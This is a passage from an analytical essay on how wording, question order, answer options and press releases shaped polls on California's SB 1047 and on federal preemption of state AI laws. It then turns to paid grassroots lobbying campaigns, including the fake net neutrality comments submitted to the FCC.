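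The legislature amended the bill in the month between the two polls, so opinion could also have changed. But AIPI finished its early August poll four days before Bold Decision started interviewing, while the same version was in print. That poll found 65% support, 37 points above the Chamber's figure. Both polls sampled people online, and errors in who answers can add several more points, but far fewer than 37.

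YouGov described the bill in a paragraph almost identical to the one David Binder Research had used. Binder interviewed Californians by telephone, email and text message in May, while YouGov interviewed Americans in every region online in September, after months of public argument about the bill. Support was 77% in one poll and 78% in the other. The paragraph itself may lead most people to support the bill wherever it is used. Or about three-quarters of Americans may want companies to test powerful AI before releasing it, which would be a genuine opinion about safety testing, though not about SB 1047. The two polls can't separate these explanations because both left out opposing arguments. None of the eight polls reported a split-sample test of its description, which would have been inexpensive and would have shown directly how much the description mattered.

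### The wordings clause by clause

Setting the descriptions side by side makes it easier to see what each client left out.

| | Chamber | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | AIPI, July | AIPI with Ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it affects | "small startup companies" | California companies developing the "most powerful AI systems" | companies that develop "advanced AI" | "developers of large AI models" |
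| What they must do | implement "orders from state bureaucrats" | test before release and add reasonable safeguards | conduct safety tests | adopt safety protocols, conduct audits and certify compliance |
| Who enforces it | a new state regulatory agency | the attorney general | not stated | a new state board and the attorney general |
| Consequence | fines of tens of millions of dollars | companies "held accountable" | liability for catastrophic harm | civil actions |
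| Reasons in favour | none | preventing financial disruption, power cuts and biological weapons | cyberattacks and biological weapons | cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Reasons against | companies, investment and jobs leave | none | less innovation, red tape, companies leaving, burden on small developers | power concentrates in the industry, open-source AI suffers |

None of these descriptions told respondents about the $100 million threshold, the most useful fact for judging whether the bill would burden ordinary businesses. Any of the pollsters could have adapted a June analysis for the California Assembly's privacy committee, which explained in a few sentences that developers of models costing at least $100 million to train would have to set up governance programmes, assess risks and submit to outside auditing.

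The Chamber and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm both gave respondents only one side, but in different ways. Rosenblatt attributed his argument to unnamed others ("Some say"), who warned that rules like SB 1047 could drive companies, investment and jobs out of California. He then asked respondents to judge "a proposal like SB 1047" in light of everything they had just read. Binder's description made the case for the bill through an example instead of explicit arguments. Respondents read that testing might show that an AI system could shut down the power grid or help create biological weapons, and that the company would then have to add safeguards. Readers are less likely to notice this kind of bias, and respondents have no opposing claim to weigh against it.

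The Chamber's description gave voters only reasons to oppose the bill, yet fewer than half opposed it and 26% chose "neutral". A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told The American Prospect it was surprising that the poll "only managed 46 percent opposition after such a push question". By contrast, when respondents heard only reasons in favour, support reached 77%. When they heard arguments on both sides, support was 59% in July and 62% in September. The university poll, whose press release describes the bill neutrally as requiring developers to adopt safety measures, found 57% support. Californians probably leaned towards the idea, though the size of the majority depended on the description. The Chamber's poll is the only one in which opponents outnumbered supporters.

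### Checking the Chamber's defence against the bill

When The American Prospect criticised the question, Denise Davis replied for the Chamber that it came directly from language in the bill, citing the text on financial penalties. The 3 July version of the bill is the fair one to check her claim against, because the legislature did not amend the bill until three days after Bold Decision finished interviewing.

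The claim about penalties is accurate. A company that had spent just over $100 million on computing power could have owed about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, and a company with a more expensive model could have owed more. The claim about a new agency is roughly right, because most people would call the Frontier Model Division a new regulator even though it would have been part of an existing agency.

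The rest of the description does not match the text. Developers would have written their own safety protocols and only had to "consider" the Division's guidance, so the Division would not have determined how companies could develop AI models. The Division's binding power was to update the definition of which models the law covered. It could not have ordered a company to act and fined it for disobeying, because the law itself set the duties and the attorney general would have had to go to court for a penalty. The word "startups" appears in the July text only in an opening passage that says startups and academic researchers should have access to computing power.

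The strongest basis for mentioning startups was the rule on fine-tuning. In July it had no minimum cost, so a company could in principle have come under the law by modifying another company's model. But this would have taken nearly a third of the computing power threshold for an original model, far more than a small company could afford. The legislature later added a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. Some self-described AI startups could afford to train a covered model, but they are not small by ordinary standards. Brookings called the claim that the bill applied directly to startups and small businesses potentially the most widespread misrepresentation of it.

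The claim about companies leaving was an opinion opponents did hold, and the Chamber labelled it as one. But respondents didn't hear that moving away would have done little to help a company, since the bill applied to anyone doing business in California.

Some of the criticism of the Chamber was also inaccurate. The American Prospect responded to the point about fines by saying that the attorney general could sue only if a model had caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. That was true of the amended bill, but under the version in print during the interviews, the attorney general could have sought a penalty for breaking the rules even if nobody had been hurt. Wiener, the bill's author, said that the Chamber had described "a made-up bill no one is authoring", but the bill did contain the penalties, though not for small companies. The Chamber has less excuse for the timing of its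 publicity. By the time the figures appeared in *Politico California* at the end of August, the legislature had already removed the agency and the fines before harm from the bill that voters had opposed.

### The same test for AIPI

In its press releases, AIPI says that the field lacks an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion" on AI, and that AIPI will fill that role. Like a trade association, it therefore has a reason to ask questions whose answers will help it.

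The main question in AIPI's July poll was fairer than the Chamber's. The poll's topline, which an allied campaign group published as the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), shows that respondents heard a case for each side, and that the opponents' case was slightly longer (55 words against 47). But AIPI wrote the opponents' case itself, and included the claim that the bill's supporters are "fear mongering". A lobbyist trying to persuade undecided voters might well have left out that attack on the supporters' motives.

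AIPI also described a milder bill than the one in print. It told respondents that developers would be liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken precautions. In July and early August, however, the bill let the attorney general sue before any harm occurred. AIPI used the same sentence in late August, after the legislature had limited lawsuits to cases of actual or imminent harm, which made the description more accurate.

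*Poll*, a press release the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) published while Anthropic was seeking amendments, reported that in early August 69% of voters wanted the law to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred and 56% wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division. Daniel Colson, who runs AIPI, called the results an "undeniable public mandate" for the bill without the companies' changes. The legislature amended both provisions anyway. In AIPI's next poll, 70% supported the bill, up from 65%. The difference may be chance, but there is no sign of the drop one would expect if voters had cared about those provisions. They were judging AIPI's description of the bill, which had not changed.

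Even in July, many answers seemed weakly held. AIPI asked respondents whether they supported the bill, had them consider eight of its provisions, and then asked whether their representatives in the legislature should vote for it. Support fell from 59% to 47%, and the share who were not sure rose from 22% to 38%. Also, 47% said a representative's support for the bill would make no difference to their own vote. Some people may approve of a bill but prefer to leave the decision to legislators, so the lower support figure isn't necessarily more accurate. AIPI's press release included the 59% but not the 47% who wanted their representatives to vote for the bill.

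Answers on individual provisions depended on whether the wording mentioned a purpose. Requiring safety measures "to prevent hazardous capabilities and risks to public safety" had 74% support and 5% opposition. Creating the Frontier Model Division, which would have overseen the safety measures, had 53% support and 13% opposition, with 34% not sure.

Other supporters of the bill held the Chamber to a standard that they did not meet themselves. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California, another of the bill's co-sponsors, told The American Prospect that the Chamber's poll was "questionable at best and devious at worst". About two weeks later, YouGov polled voters for an affiliated group, using the paragraph that described the bill without any opposing argument. Economic Security California Action released the results with a statement from Olle that the public wanted "commonsense guardrails".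 YouGov did print the full question in its topline and state that the margin of error did not cover bias in who took part.

### A questionnaire written by opponents and supporters

Colson wrote the joint poll in response to this kind of argument, with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who is sceptical of AI regulation. They agreed on a description that gave the bill's official title, its main requirements (safety protocols, audits and certification), the new state board and the attorney general's power to sue, followed by arguments against and for the bill of about equal length. Respondents favoured the bill by 62% to 25%, with majority support among Democrats, independents and Republicans. AIPI did not explain in its announcement what Colson or Ball gave up to reach agreement.

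The 62% is more persuasive than any of AIPI's earlier figures because opponents of the bill could no longer complain that a supporter had chosen the words. It lies between the 59% and 65% that AIPI found on its own in July and early August, but is 8 points below the 70% of late August. AIPI's own question may therefore have inflated support somewhat, though by far less than the gap between its polls and the Chamber's.

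But a second critic might have insisted on different arguments. The main question included specialists' argument that the bill would concentrate power in the AI industry and harm open-source AI, which developers release for anyone to use and modify. It left out the Chamber's worries about jobs, fines and companies leaving the state. Voters probably find it easier to picture a lost job than a concentrated industry, but nobody tested whether the Chamber's arguments would have lowered the 62%. The description also mentioned "large AI models" without saying how large, and it quoted the title "Safe and Secure Innovation" act, which the bill's supporters wrote.

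Later questions in the same poll gave voters more of the opposing case. When Colson and Ball set out a fuller list of arguments, including that AI laws should concentrate on current harms and that Washington should deal with long-term risks, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% more with the opponents. When they named prominent people on each side, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton as supporters and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, as an opponent, the split was 48% to 33%, with 19% unsure. The supporters' lead fell from 37 points to 26 and then to 15. Because the questions differ, the decline does not measure lost support for the bill, but it does suggest what a well-funded campaign against the bill might have achieved with voters who had only just heard of it. AIPI's headline used the widest lead, "2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose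 it".

Writing a questionnaire jointly makes the description of a bill fairer, and a regulator could also ask rival groups to do this. But joint writing can't give respondents an opinion they didn't have before the interview. The university poll, conducted over the same days, found that 57% of likely voters supported the bill and 15% opposed it. More than a quarter took neither side, even after the bill had been in the national news for a month.

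### After the veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), his stated objection was that the bill would have applied strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings. No poll had asked voters about that objection. On the same day, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) named experts who would help develop an alternative, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had argued publicly that the bill would hurt small developers and open-source AI.

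The expert group's work helped lead to SB 53, which Wiener wrote and Newsom signed in September 2025, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and protects employees who report dangers.

In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a system of independent AI auditors. From 2029 only auditors on a state register may check whether AI companies have the internal controls that state law requires. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it feared a separate Californian standard. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported them. Nine days after signing them, Newsom ordered state agencies to write new AI safety rules. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop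 new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed and followed alarm over incidents in which AI systems had gone out of control.

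## How question order, forced choices and headlines enlarge a majority

Republican leaders in Congress and the Trump administration have tried to override state AI rules, including California's, through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI regulations for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a second failed attempt to add preemption to legislation that Congress had to pass. President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 telling the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court.

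As of early December 2026, Congress has not overridden state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from adding some kinds of obligations on AI developers. It also reports that the bill's authors are rewriting it to protect stronger state laws. Democrats take control of the House in January.

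Both sides of the fight over a ten-year ban on state AI regulation have quoted polls. In June 2025 TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, announced that 76% of voters preferred a single national AI policy. Later that month the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank whose scholars had criticised the ban, reported in *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) that 55% of voters opposed blocking state regulation and 18% supported it. Most of the difference comes from the answer choices each group offered. TechNet also asked its main question twice and announced only the higher result.

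### TechNet's questions in order

The polling firm Morning Consult interviewed 2,065 registered voters online for TechNet on 3 and 4 June, less than two weeks after the House vote. TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) includes the full questionnaire, so readers can follow the interview as respondents did. The first five questions covered the direction of the country, Trump's performance and respondents' own use of AI. The rest came in this order:

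| Question | What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TN6 | Which country leads in AI | 47% US, 26% China |
| TN7 | Whether adversaries like China could be winning | 70% concerned |
| TN8 | A single national standard would help America set the world's standards | 63% agreed |
| TN9 | One national policy, or 50 state policies | 71% national, 29% states |
| TN10 | Over 1,000 state bills could make it harder to beat China | 67% concerned |
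| TN11 | Five statements on startups, China and state laws | 62% to 70% agreed |
| TN12 | Which approach would create more jobs | 73% national, 27% states |
| TN13 | Startups could struggle with conflicting state laws | about two-thirds concerned |
| TN14 | States may lack the knowledge to find security flaws and should not set national security standards | 69% agreed |
| TN15 | The same choice as TN9 | 76% national, 24% states |

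None of these questions mentioned the ten-year ban that was then before the Senate. The ban would have stopped states from regulating AI and put no federal rules in place, whereas TechNet asked people to choose between two sets of rules. A voter who wanted strict national safety standards and a voter who wanted almost no regulation could both have picked "a single national development policy". The 76% is therefore weak evidence of how voters would have judged the bill in Congress that month.

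### Two options and no way out

Morning Consult told respondents to choose between the two policies "even if neither is exactly right". It offered no "don't know" option, although most of the other questions had one and 22% of respondents had just chosen it on TN8. In experiments in the 1970s, Schuman and Presser found that an explicit "no opinion" option typically drew about a fifth of a sample or somewhat more, usually without much changing the balance among everyone else. If 22% had opted out of TechNet's question without changing the balance, the result would have been about 55% to 23%, still a large lead for national policy.

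The lack of a middle option matters more. Federal law in the United States often sets a minimum that states may exceed, as with the minimum wage. A voter who wanted AI law to work that way had to choose between one policy for the whole country and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". The second option sounds chaotic, and nothing in the first indicates that state laws would disappear.

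Support for a policy can depend heavily on the alternative offered. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, 63% chose a temporary ban on building more powerful AI systems when the only other choice was no regulation. When the next question replaced "no regulation" with safety requirements for developers, support among the same people for an almost identically worded ban fell to 21%. Support for a ban on local data centres was 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, and 38% when it was data centres with safeguards.

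*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on the survey, interprets the 63% more as a rejection of the unregulated alternative than as support for prohibition. That seems right, and by the same reasoning part of TechNet's 71% was a rejection of 50 different rulebooks. The reasoning also applies to the institute's own best result, in which voters preferred safety requirements to no regulation by 78% to 8%. The no-regulation option would have placed all responsibility for illegal activity on people who use AI models, which few voters of either party wanted.

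Morning Consult repeated TechNet's question on 22–24 November 2025, when Republican leaders were considering preemption in the defence bill. Respondents again split 71% to 29% the first time they were asked. *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll published by the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, whose interviews began on 24 November, found that 34% chose a single national standard that states could not add to, 53% chose a national minimum that states could exceed, and 13% weren't sure. Excluding those who weren't sure, 39% wanted the single standard, compared with TechNet's 71%.

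The additional option also revealed a split between the parties. In TechNet's final question in November, 76% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats supported one national policy. In the Demand Progress poll, 46% of Republicans but only 24% of Democrats wanted a national standard that states couldn't exceed.

But Demand Progress had also primed its voters before asking this question, which was its sixteenth. It had already asked whether they trusted technology companies and whether those companies had too much influence. It had also told Democrats, in five successive questions, that the bill to stop states from regulating AI came mainly from Donald Trump and some Republicans. The number of people answering had fallen from 2,257 to 1,529, and the topline does not explain why. If people who were tired of the subject gave up, those who remained may have held stronger views.

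On a question near the start of the same poll, without the partisan material, 52% said states should be allowed to make their own AI laws and 35% said they should not. The 35% is close to the 34% who later chose the single national standard, so the questions in between probably did not create the result, though they may have widened the gap between the parties.

### Statements that invite agreement

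In TN8, TN11 and TN14, Morning Consult asked people to agree or disagree with a statement. This format produces agreement bias: some respondents agree with almost any reasonable-sounding claim, out of politeness or because it takes less thought than finding an objection. In a 1974 experiment by Schuman and Presser, about 60% of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 57% of another group agreed that social conditions were more to blame. When a third group had to choose between the two explanations, 46% blamed individuals. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick later averaged several such experiments and found that 52% of people agreed with a statement, while 42% disagreed with its opposite.

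None of TechNet's seven statements in June made a case for state laws. Agreement stayed between 62% and 70% whether the statement concerned startups, China or states controlling products for the rest of the country. Voters may have had a consistent view, or they may have been agreeing out of habit. If that habit added the ten points that Krosnick's average suggests, most of these statements would still have had majority support without it. TechNet could have tested for this habit by giving half the sample the opposite statements.

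Voters can agree with an industry argument without supporting the industry's policy. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from CISSM at the University of Maryland, reported that Americans were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, but that majorities in both parties favoured all five regulatory proposals they considered. A voter can accept that 50 sets of state rules would be hard on a small company and still want her own state to regulate AI.

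Some of TechNet's statements were also double-barrelled, meaning they asked for one answer to two claims. TN14 combined the claims that state and local authorities may lack the knowledge to identify security flaws and that they should not set national security standards. Someone who thought her state had excellent engineers but considered national security a federal job could not answer accurately. Researchers can't apply a standard correction for this, because the distortion depends on which half each person answers.

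The most popular of TechNet's five statements in TN11, with 70% agreeing, described national standards as crucial for companies working across state lines and added that they "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents". Four questions later, 76% chose a single national policy, but many of them may have assumed that their state would keep some power over AI. The reassurance made the national option more attractive, but it also made the 76% weaker evidence for blocking state laws.

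Opponents of preemption have written statements of the same kind. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group focused on children's use of media and technology, hired the polling firm Echelon Insights in May 2025. The group's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI* (2025) reported 81% agreement with a sentence that called AI exciting, said it brought risks, and concluded that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". Respondents who disagreed only with the conclusion had to reject the whole sentence. In AIPI's 2026 poll, 84% agreed that there was a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure this risk was addressed. AIPI wrote that it had presented most policy options to voters with the strongest objection to them, but it presented this statement and the next two without one, and these three drew the highest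 support in its report.

### The same question twice

Earlier questions can change later answers by bringing a consideration to mind or by making people want to be consistent. In 1948 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should admit reporters from Communist countries. When this question came first, 36% said yes. When it followed a question about whether Communist countries should admit American reporters, 73% said yes, presumably because it seemed unfair to refuse what they had just asked of others. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found 55% when the question came first and 75% when it came second.

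Order can also lower support. Schuman and Presser found that 61% of respondents would allow a legal abortion for a married woman who wanted no more children if that question came first, but only 48% would if it came right after a question about a serious defect in the baby. Her reason may have seemed weaker by comparison. Pollsters can't reliably predict the direction or size of an order effect, so they need a split-sample experiment to measure it.

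TechNet's increase from 71% to 76% was modest by comparison. Before rounding, support for the national option rose 4.3 points, or 88 of the 2,065 respondents after weighting. The same people answered both times, so the margin of error for comparing two separate polls does not apply. Even if a fifth of them had switched in one direction or the other, chance would explain a net change of only about two points, so the shift was probably real.

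The cause of the shift is less certain because Morning Consult had no comparison group. In TechNet's poll, only TN13 included an opposing case, and it gave 58 words to the argument that state laws would hurt startups and 17 to the case for letting states lead. Morning Consult then asked how worried respondents were about startups instead of which side they agreed with. When it returned to the main question, it told them that "people change their mind over the course of a survey", which may have encouraged some to switch.

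TechNet's November *National Tracking Poll* (2025) put 12 items between the first and second time it asked the question, up from nine in June, and added warnings that state rules would weaken America's response to national security threats. The majority grew by 4.1 points, from 71% to 75%. The extra statements do not seem to have persuaded any more people. Perhaps those who could be persuaded had already changed their minds, or perhaps most of the increase came from inviting people to reconsider.

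The first answer was not a clean baseline either, because respondents had already thought about losing the AI race to China and read a statement in favour of a national standard. In November they had also considered whether other countries were moving faster than the United States.

TechNet tested the wording of one slogan on a split sample in November. Half the sample read that "individual states" should not control the development of AI products for the rest of the country, and the other half read the same claim about "large states like California or Texas". Agreement was 64% in the first group and 60% in the second, which could be chance, but disagreement rose from 17% to 23%, which probably was not. This result would help a campaign decide whether to attack California by name. TechNet could have used the same method to test question order, by asking half its sample the main question before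 anything about China or startups, but it did not.

Question order explains about four points of TechNet's 76%. The choice of answer options probably explains many more, since the result of TechNet's first asking in November differed from the Demand Progress result by 37 points. Criticism of only the second asking therefore misses what is probably the larger problem.

### From questionnaire to press release

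In its June press release, TechNet (2025) wrote that 76% preferred a single policy "after hearing about options for regulating AI development". It did not mention the 71%, and readers could not tell from the phrase that nearly everything voters had heard favoured one option. In November, TechNet (2025) dropped that phrase and announced that "the vast majority of Americans (75%)" wanted a single national AI policy, wording that suggests Morning Consult had asked them only once.

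TechNet also changed the meaning of statements that respondents had agreed with. Both surveys included the statement that states "should not set national security standards". In November, 68% agreed, and TechNet reported that they thought states "should not set security standards when it comes to AI". Without the word "national", the finding also covers a state rule requiring a hospital's AI system to protect patients' records. In June, TechNet reported agreement that states "may not have the knowledge and capacity" as a belief that they do not have it. It also described the flaws as ones that state AI laws might create, though the question did not.

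Another June finding was that 69% of voters believed a patchwork of state laws would "entrench big AI developers". They had actually agreed that keeping up with 50 changing sets of laws would make it harder for smaller companies to develop AI. Large developers might benefit from that, but nobody asked voters about them.

The subheading of the November release went further, claiming that Americans overwhelmingly preferred "Congress — Not Individual States or Other Entities" to lead on AI policy. Morning Consult had asked whether the decision should come from Congress, the president or someone else. Congress received 49%, the president 17% and someone else 14%, while 21% had no opinion. Congress had the largest share but not a majority, and the results could not show that voters preferred it to the states, because the question did not list them.

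Groups that oppose preemption also overstate their poll results. In a highlight for readers to share from its November 2025 poll report, the Institute for Family Studies claimed that "majorities across parties" rejected blocking states from regulating AI. Among Trump voters, however, 43% were opposed, 25% were in favour and 32% were unsure, so opponents were not a majority. Common Sense Media wrote that Americans "strongly oppose" the ten-year ban, but according to Mahoning Matters, the 59% it reported included people who only somewhat opposed it. The Institute for Family Studies published the two groups separately in June, and 36% were strongly opposed.

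AIPI described preemption as "the weakest proposal tested" in 2026, because only 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI. Two other options in the same survey drew less support, with 8% choosing no regulation of AI and 6% choosing local data centres with no AI rules. The preemption question also offered three options, which makes a low share for any one of them more likely than if there were two.

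### Polls on blocking state laws

Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies asked about preemption without offering any national policy. That reflected the situation in 2025, when the House had passed a ban on state AI laws with no federal rules to replace them. Their questions were closer than TechNet's to the decision Congress faced.

In June, the institute asked whether people would support Congress blocking states from regulating AI for ten years. Its own article explained that the Senate was by then considering a milder version, which would let states regulate AI if they gave up some federal funding for broadband and AI. Respondents also didn't hear the supporters' main arguments, that state rules could slow American companies in their competition with China and that federal rules would come later. Someone who expected Congress to act soon might have been more willing to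 stop the states in the meantime.

Two of the polls may have given voters another reason to object by asking about a measure bundled into an unrelated bill. Common Sense Media's pollster asked about putting the ban in a budget bill, and in November the Institute for Family Studies asked about putting preemption in a military spending bill. The bundling probably had little effect, because 55% were opposed in the institute's June poll, which mentioned no such bill, compared with 57% in November. YouGov conducted both of the institute's polls and let people answer "not sure", which about a quarter did each time.

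The table compares the main results. "Restrict states" covers different proposals, from an outright ban on state laws to a national policy whose effect on those laws is unspecified.

| Poll | Date | What voters considered | Restrict states | Leave states free | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | May 2025 | Ten-year ban on state rules, in a budget bill | not in the release | 59% | not in the release |
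| TechNet | June 2025 | One national policy or 50 state policies | 71%, then 76% | 29%, then 24% | not offered |
| Institute for Family Studies | June 2025 | Ten-year block on state regulation | 18% | 55% | 27% |
| Institute for Family Studies | November 2025 | Block on state regulation, in a military spending bill | 19% | 57% | 24% |
| TechNet | November 2025 | One national policy or 50 state policies | 71%, then 75% | 29%, then 25% | not offered |
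| Demand Progress | November 2025 | National standard as a limit, or as a minimum | 34% | 53% | 13% |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | Bar states, let them act until Congress does, or let them set their own rules | 16% | 50% until Congress acts, 20% with no end date | 14% |

The June 2025 results can both be true. If TechNet's first figure and the Institute for Family Studies' figure are right for all voters, 71% prefer one national policy to 50 state ones and 55% oppose a ten-year block on state rules. These add up to 126%, so at least 26% of voters must hold both views, and as many as 55% could. These voters might want Congress to write the rules, but want their states to keep their own until it does.

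Common Sense Media found that 73% of voters want both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. In a May 2026 Fox News poll that also let people give responsibility to more than one level of government, 51% said the federal government should have a great deal of responsibility and 39% said the same of state governments (Balara, 2026). So voters seem to want federal rules, as TechNet claimed. They also oppose stopping states from acting while there are no federal rules, as its critics claimed. Neither result settles whether states should lose their powers once federal rules exist.

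### When Congress offers rules of its own

That question became more pressing in 2026, because the new federal bills would impose duties on AI developers as well as limit the states. AIPI's poll in June came closest to asking about it. Half of voters would let states regulate "until Congress passes federal legislation", 20% would let states set their own rules and 16% would not let states regulate at all. AIPI added the first two figures and reported that 70% wanted states to keep some authority. TechNet could have added the 50% and the 16% and announced that 66% would accept an end to state regulation once Congress acts. Both sums are correct, and both include the half of voters who chose the middle answer.

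AIPI gave those voters no way to choose a federal minimum that states could exceed. Some of the 50% may have wanted federal law to replace state law, while others may have wanted states to fill the gap without thinking about what would happen afterwards. In an earlier poll, Demand Progress described a federal standard with transparency requirements for major AI companies, and 56% said it would still make sense to let states go further, while 31% said it would make sense to stop them. But this was the last question in the poll, and only 1,468 of the original 2,257 people answered it.

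The Tech Oversight Project polled the districts of Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Republican and the Democrat behind the main federal bill, and focused on what states would lose. Its *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reported that 56% in Obernolte's district and 63% in Trahan's opposed efforts to weaken state laws on catastrophic risk. "Weaken" is the critics' description of the bill, and few people favour weakening protection against a catastrophe. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a draft of the federal legislation took many of its safety provisions from existing state laws and would have preempted, for three years, only laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models. The announced results do not show how constituents would weigh those federal protections against the state laws they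 might lose.

The bill also changed after the May interviews. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). That text would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but it leaves in place state protections for minors and state rules for people and companies that use AI. The Tech Oversight Project had feared that companies would use preemption to escape state laws on chatbots, and found 58% and 71% opposed to weakening those laws. Those two figures are poor evidence about the bill, because a state's power to protect children from chatbots would be much safer under the July text.

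In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. This is close to the arrangement that 53% chose in the Demand Progress poll, and TechNet never offered it to voters. Members of the new House will have to choose between a floor and a ceiling. Only one of these polls offered voters that choice, and it had lost about a third of its respondents by that question.

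## Paid grassroots campaigns in earlier regulatory fights

Unlike an opinion poll, a letter gives an official a constituent's name and address. Companies can pay for letters too, along with phone calls, petitions and comments on proposed rules. The sociologist Edward Walker (2012) estimated in *Grass Roots Mobilization, by Corporate America* that the American consultants who organise this support were an industry worth about $1 billion a year. Walker (2014) wrote in *The Industry Behind Turbotax's Astroturfing* that nearly 40% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, appeared on at least one consultant's client list. Companies hire these consultants most often when they face protests or controversy, and heavily regulated industries appear to be among their biggest customers.

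### How a company buys public support

A campaign starts when a company, or several companies pooling their money through a trade association, hires a lobbying or public relations firm to run a campaign to stop or change a rule. Walker found that former political campaign staff had founded many of these firms to earn money between elections, using their skills in reaching voters. Others are branches of large public relations companies.

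The hired firm then needs a group to speak for the cause, and may create one if no suitable group exists. The group's name usually describes its supporters, not its funders. Walker's examples include Americans Against Food Taxes, financed by the soft drink industry, and Citizens for Fire Safety, backed by makers of flame-retardant chemicals.

Next the firm uses email, phone or social media to recruit people to sign, and it may pay other companies to do this. Officials tend to discount letters from a company's managers and shareholders, so consultants look for people with no obvious reason to take the client's side. Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, opposed a plan to let the US tax authority fill in people's returns for them. Consultants working for Intuit and allied industry groups recruited religious leaders and officials of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. The recruits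 argued that the change could harm disadvantaged people.

Finally, the group or its contractors deliver the messages to officials, as letters and calls to legislators or as comments to US agencies. Under a procedure called notice and comment, an agency publishes a proposed rule and must consider what the public submits. An official who opens a message sees the signer's name, and perhaps the group's, but often not the funder's.

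### Three degrees of deception

Paying to organise supporters is not deceptive in itself. In 2004 the casino chain Harrah's set up a coalition, Winning Together, to organise its employees and suppliers. People whose income depends on a casino may well oppose a rule that would hurt it, and an official who knows that the casino organised them can take that into account. Opponents of a bill can also mobilise people. When film and television studios organised their workers to support bills against online piracy, Google and Wikipedia asked their users to protest, and the bills failed.

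A campaign becomes astroturfing when it presents paid support as spontaneous and hides who is paying. The signers may be sincere, but officials don't know that a company paid to find them, so they have no reason to ask how many other people the company approached. These campaigns often work through a front group, an organisation that speaks in its own name on behalf of a funder it doesn't clearly disclose. For example, for-profit colleges responded to questions about student debt by creating Students for Academic Choice, a student-led organisation that looked like a grassroots group.

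Inventing supporters is even worse. When a contractor submits messages in the names of people who never agreed to them or who do not exist, the official learns nothing about anyone's opinion.

Walker argued that the most deceptive campaigns often backfire because journalists and advocacy groups are likely to expose them. That claim is hard to check, since nobody can count the campaigns that were never exposed. In the largest known case, the campaign was exposed after the agency had made its decision.

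### The net neutrality comments

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all content equally, without blocking it, slowing it down or charging extra for faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, adopted rules to enforce it while Barack Obama was president. The broadband industry sued to stop the rules and lost. In 2017, under a new chairman, Ajit Pai, the FCC proposed to repeal them and asked for public comments. It received more than 22 million, a record.

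The New York Attorney General's office investigated whether people had used New Yorkers' identities in these comments without permission. Attorney General Letitia James published the findings in *Fake Comments* in May 2021. Investigators judged nearly 18 million comments, about four in every five, to be fake (Arbel 2021, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press), and traced them to three sources.

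| Source | Comments | Position on repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Broadband industry campaign | more than 8.5 million | in favour |
| A 19-year-old student in California | more than 7.7 million | against |
| Unidentified source | more than 1.6 million | against |
| Everyone else | about 4 million | in favour and against |

The industry campaign began in April 2017. Its funders included Broadband for America, a non-profit group that spent $4.2 million. The group's executive committee came from broadband companies and their trade associations. Its website lists AT&T and Comcast as members, but the Attorney General's office did not name the companies that took part. According to MediaPost, the office said three of them had more than 65 million American subscribers combined.

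Pai already supported repeal, so the campaign did not need to persuade him. The industry hoped public support would give him "volume and intellectual cover", according to a quotation in Law & Crime, a legal news site. A broadband executive who had once chaired the FCC wrote in an email that Pai could then "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position".

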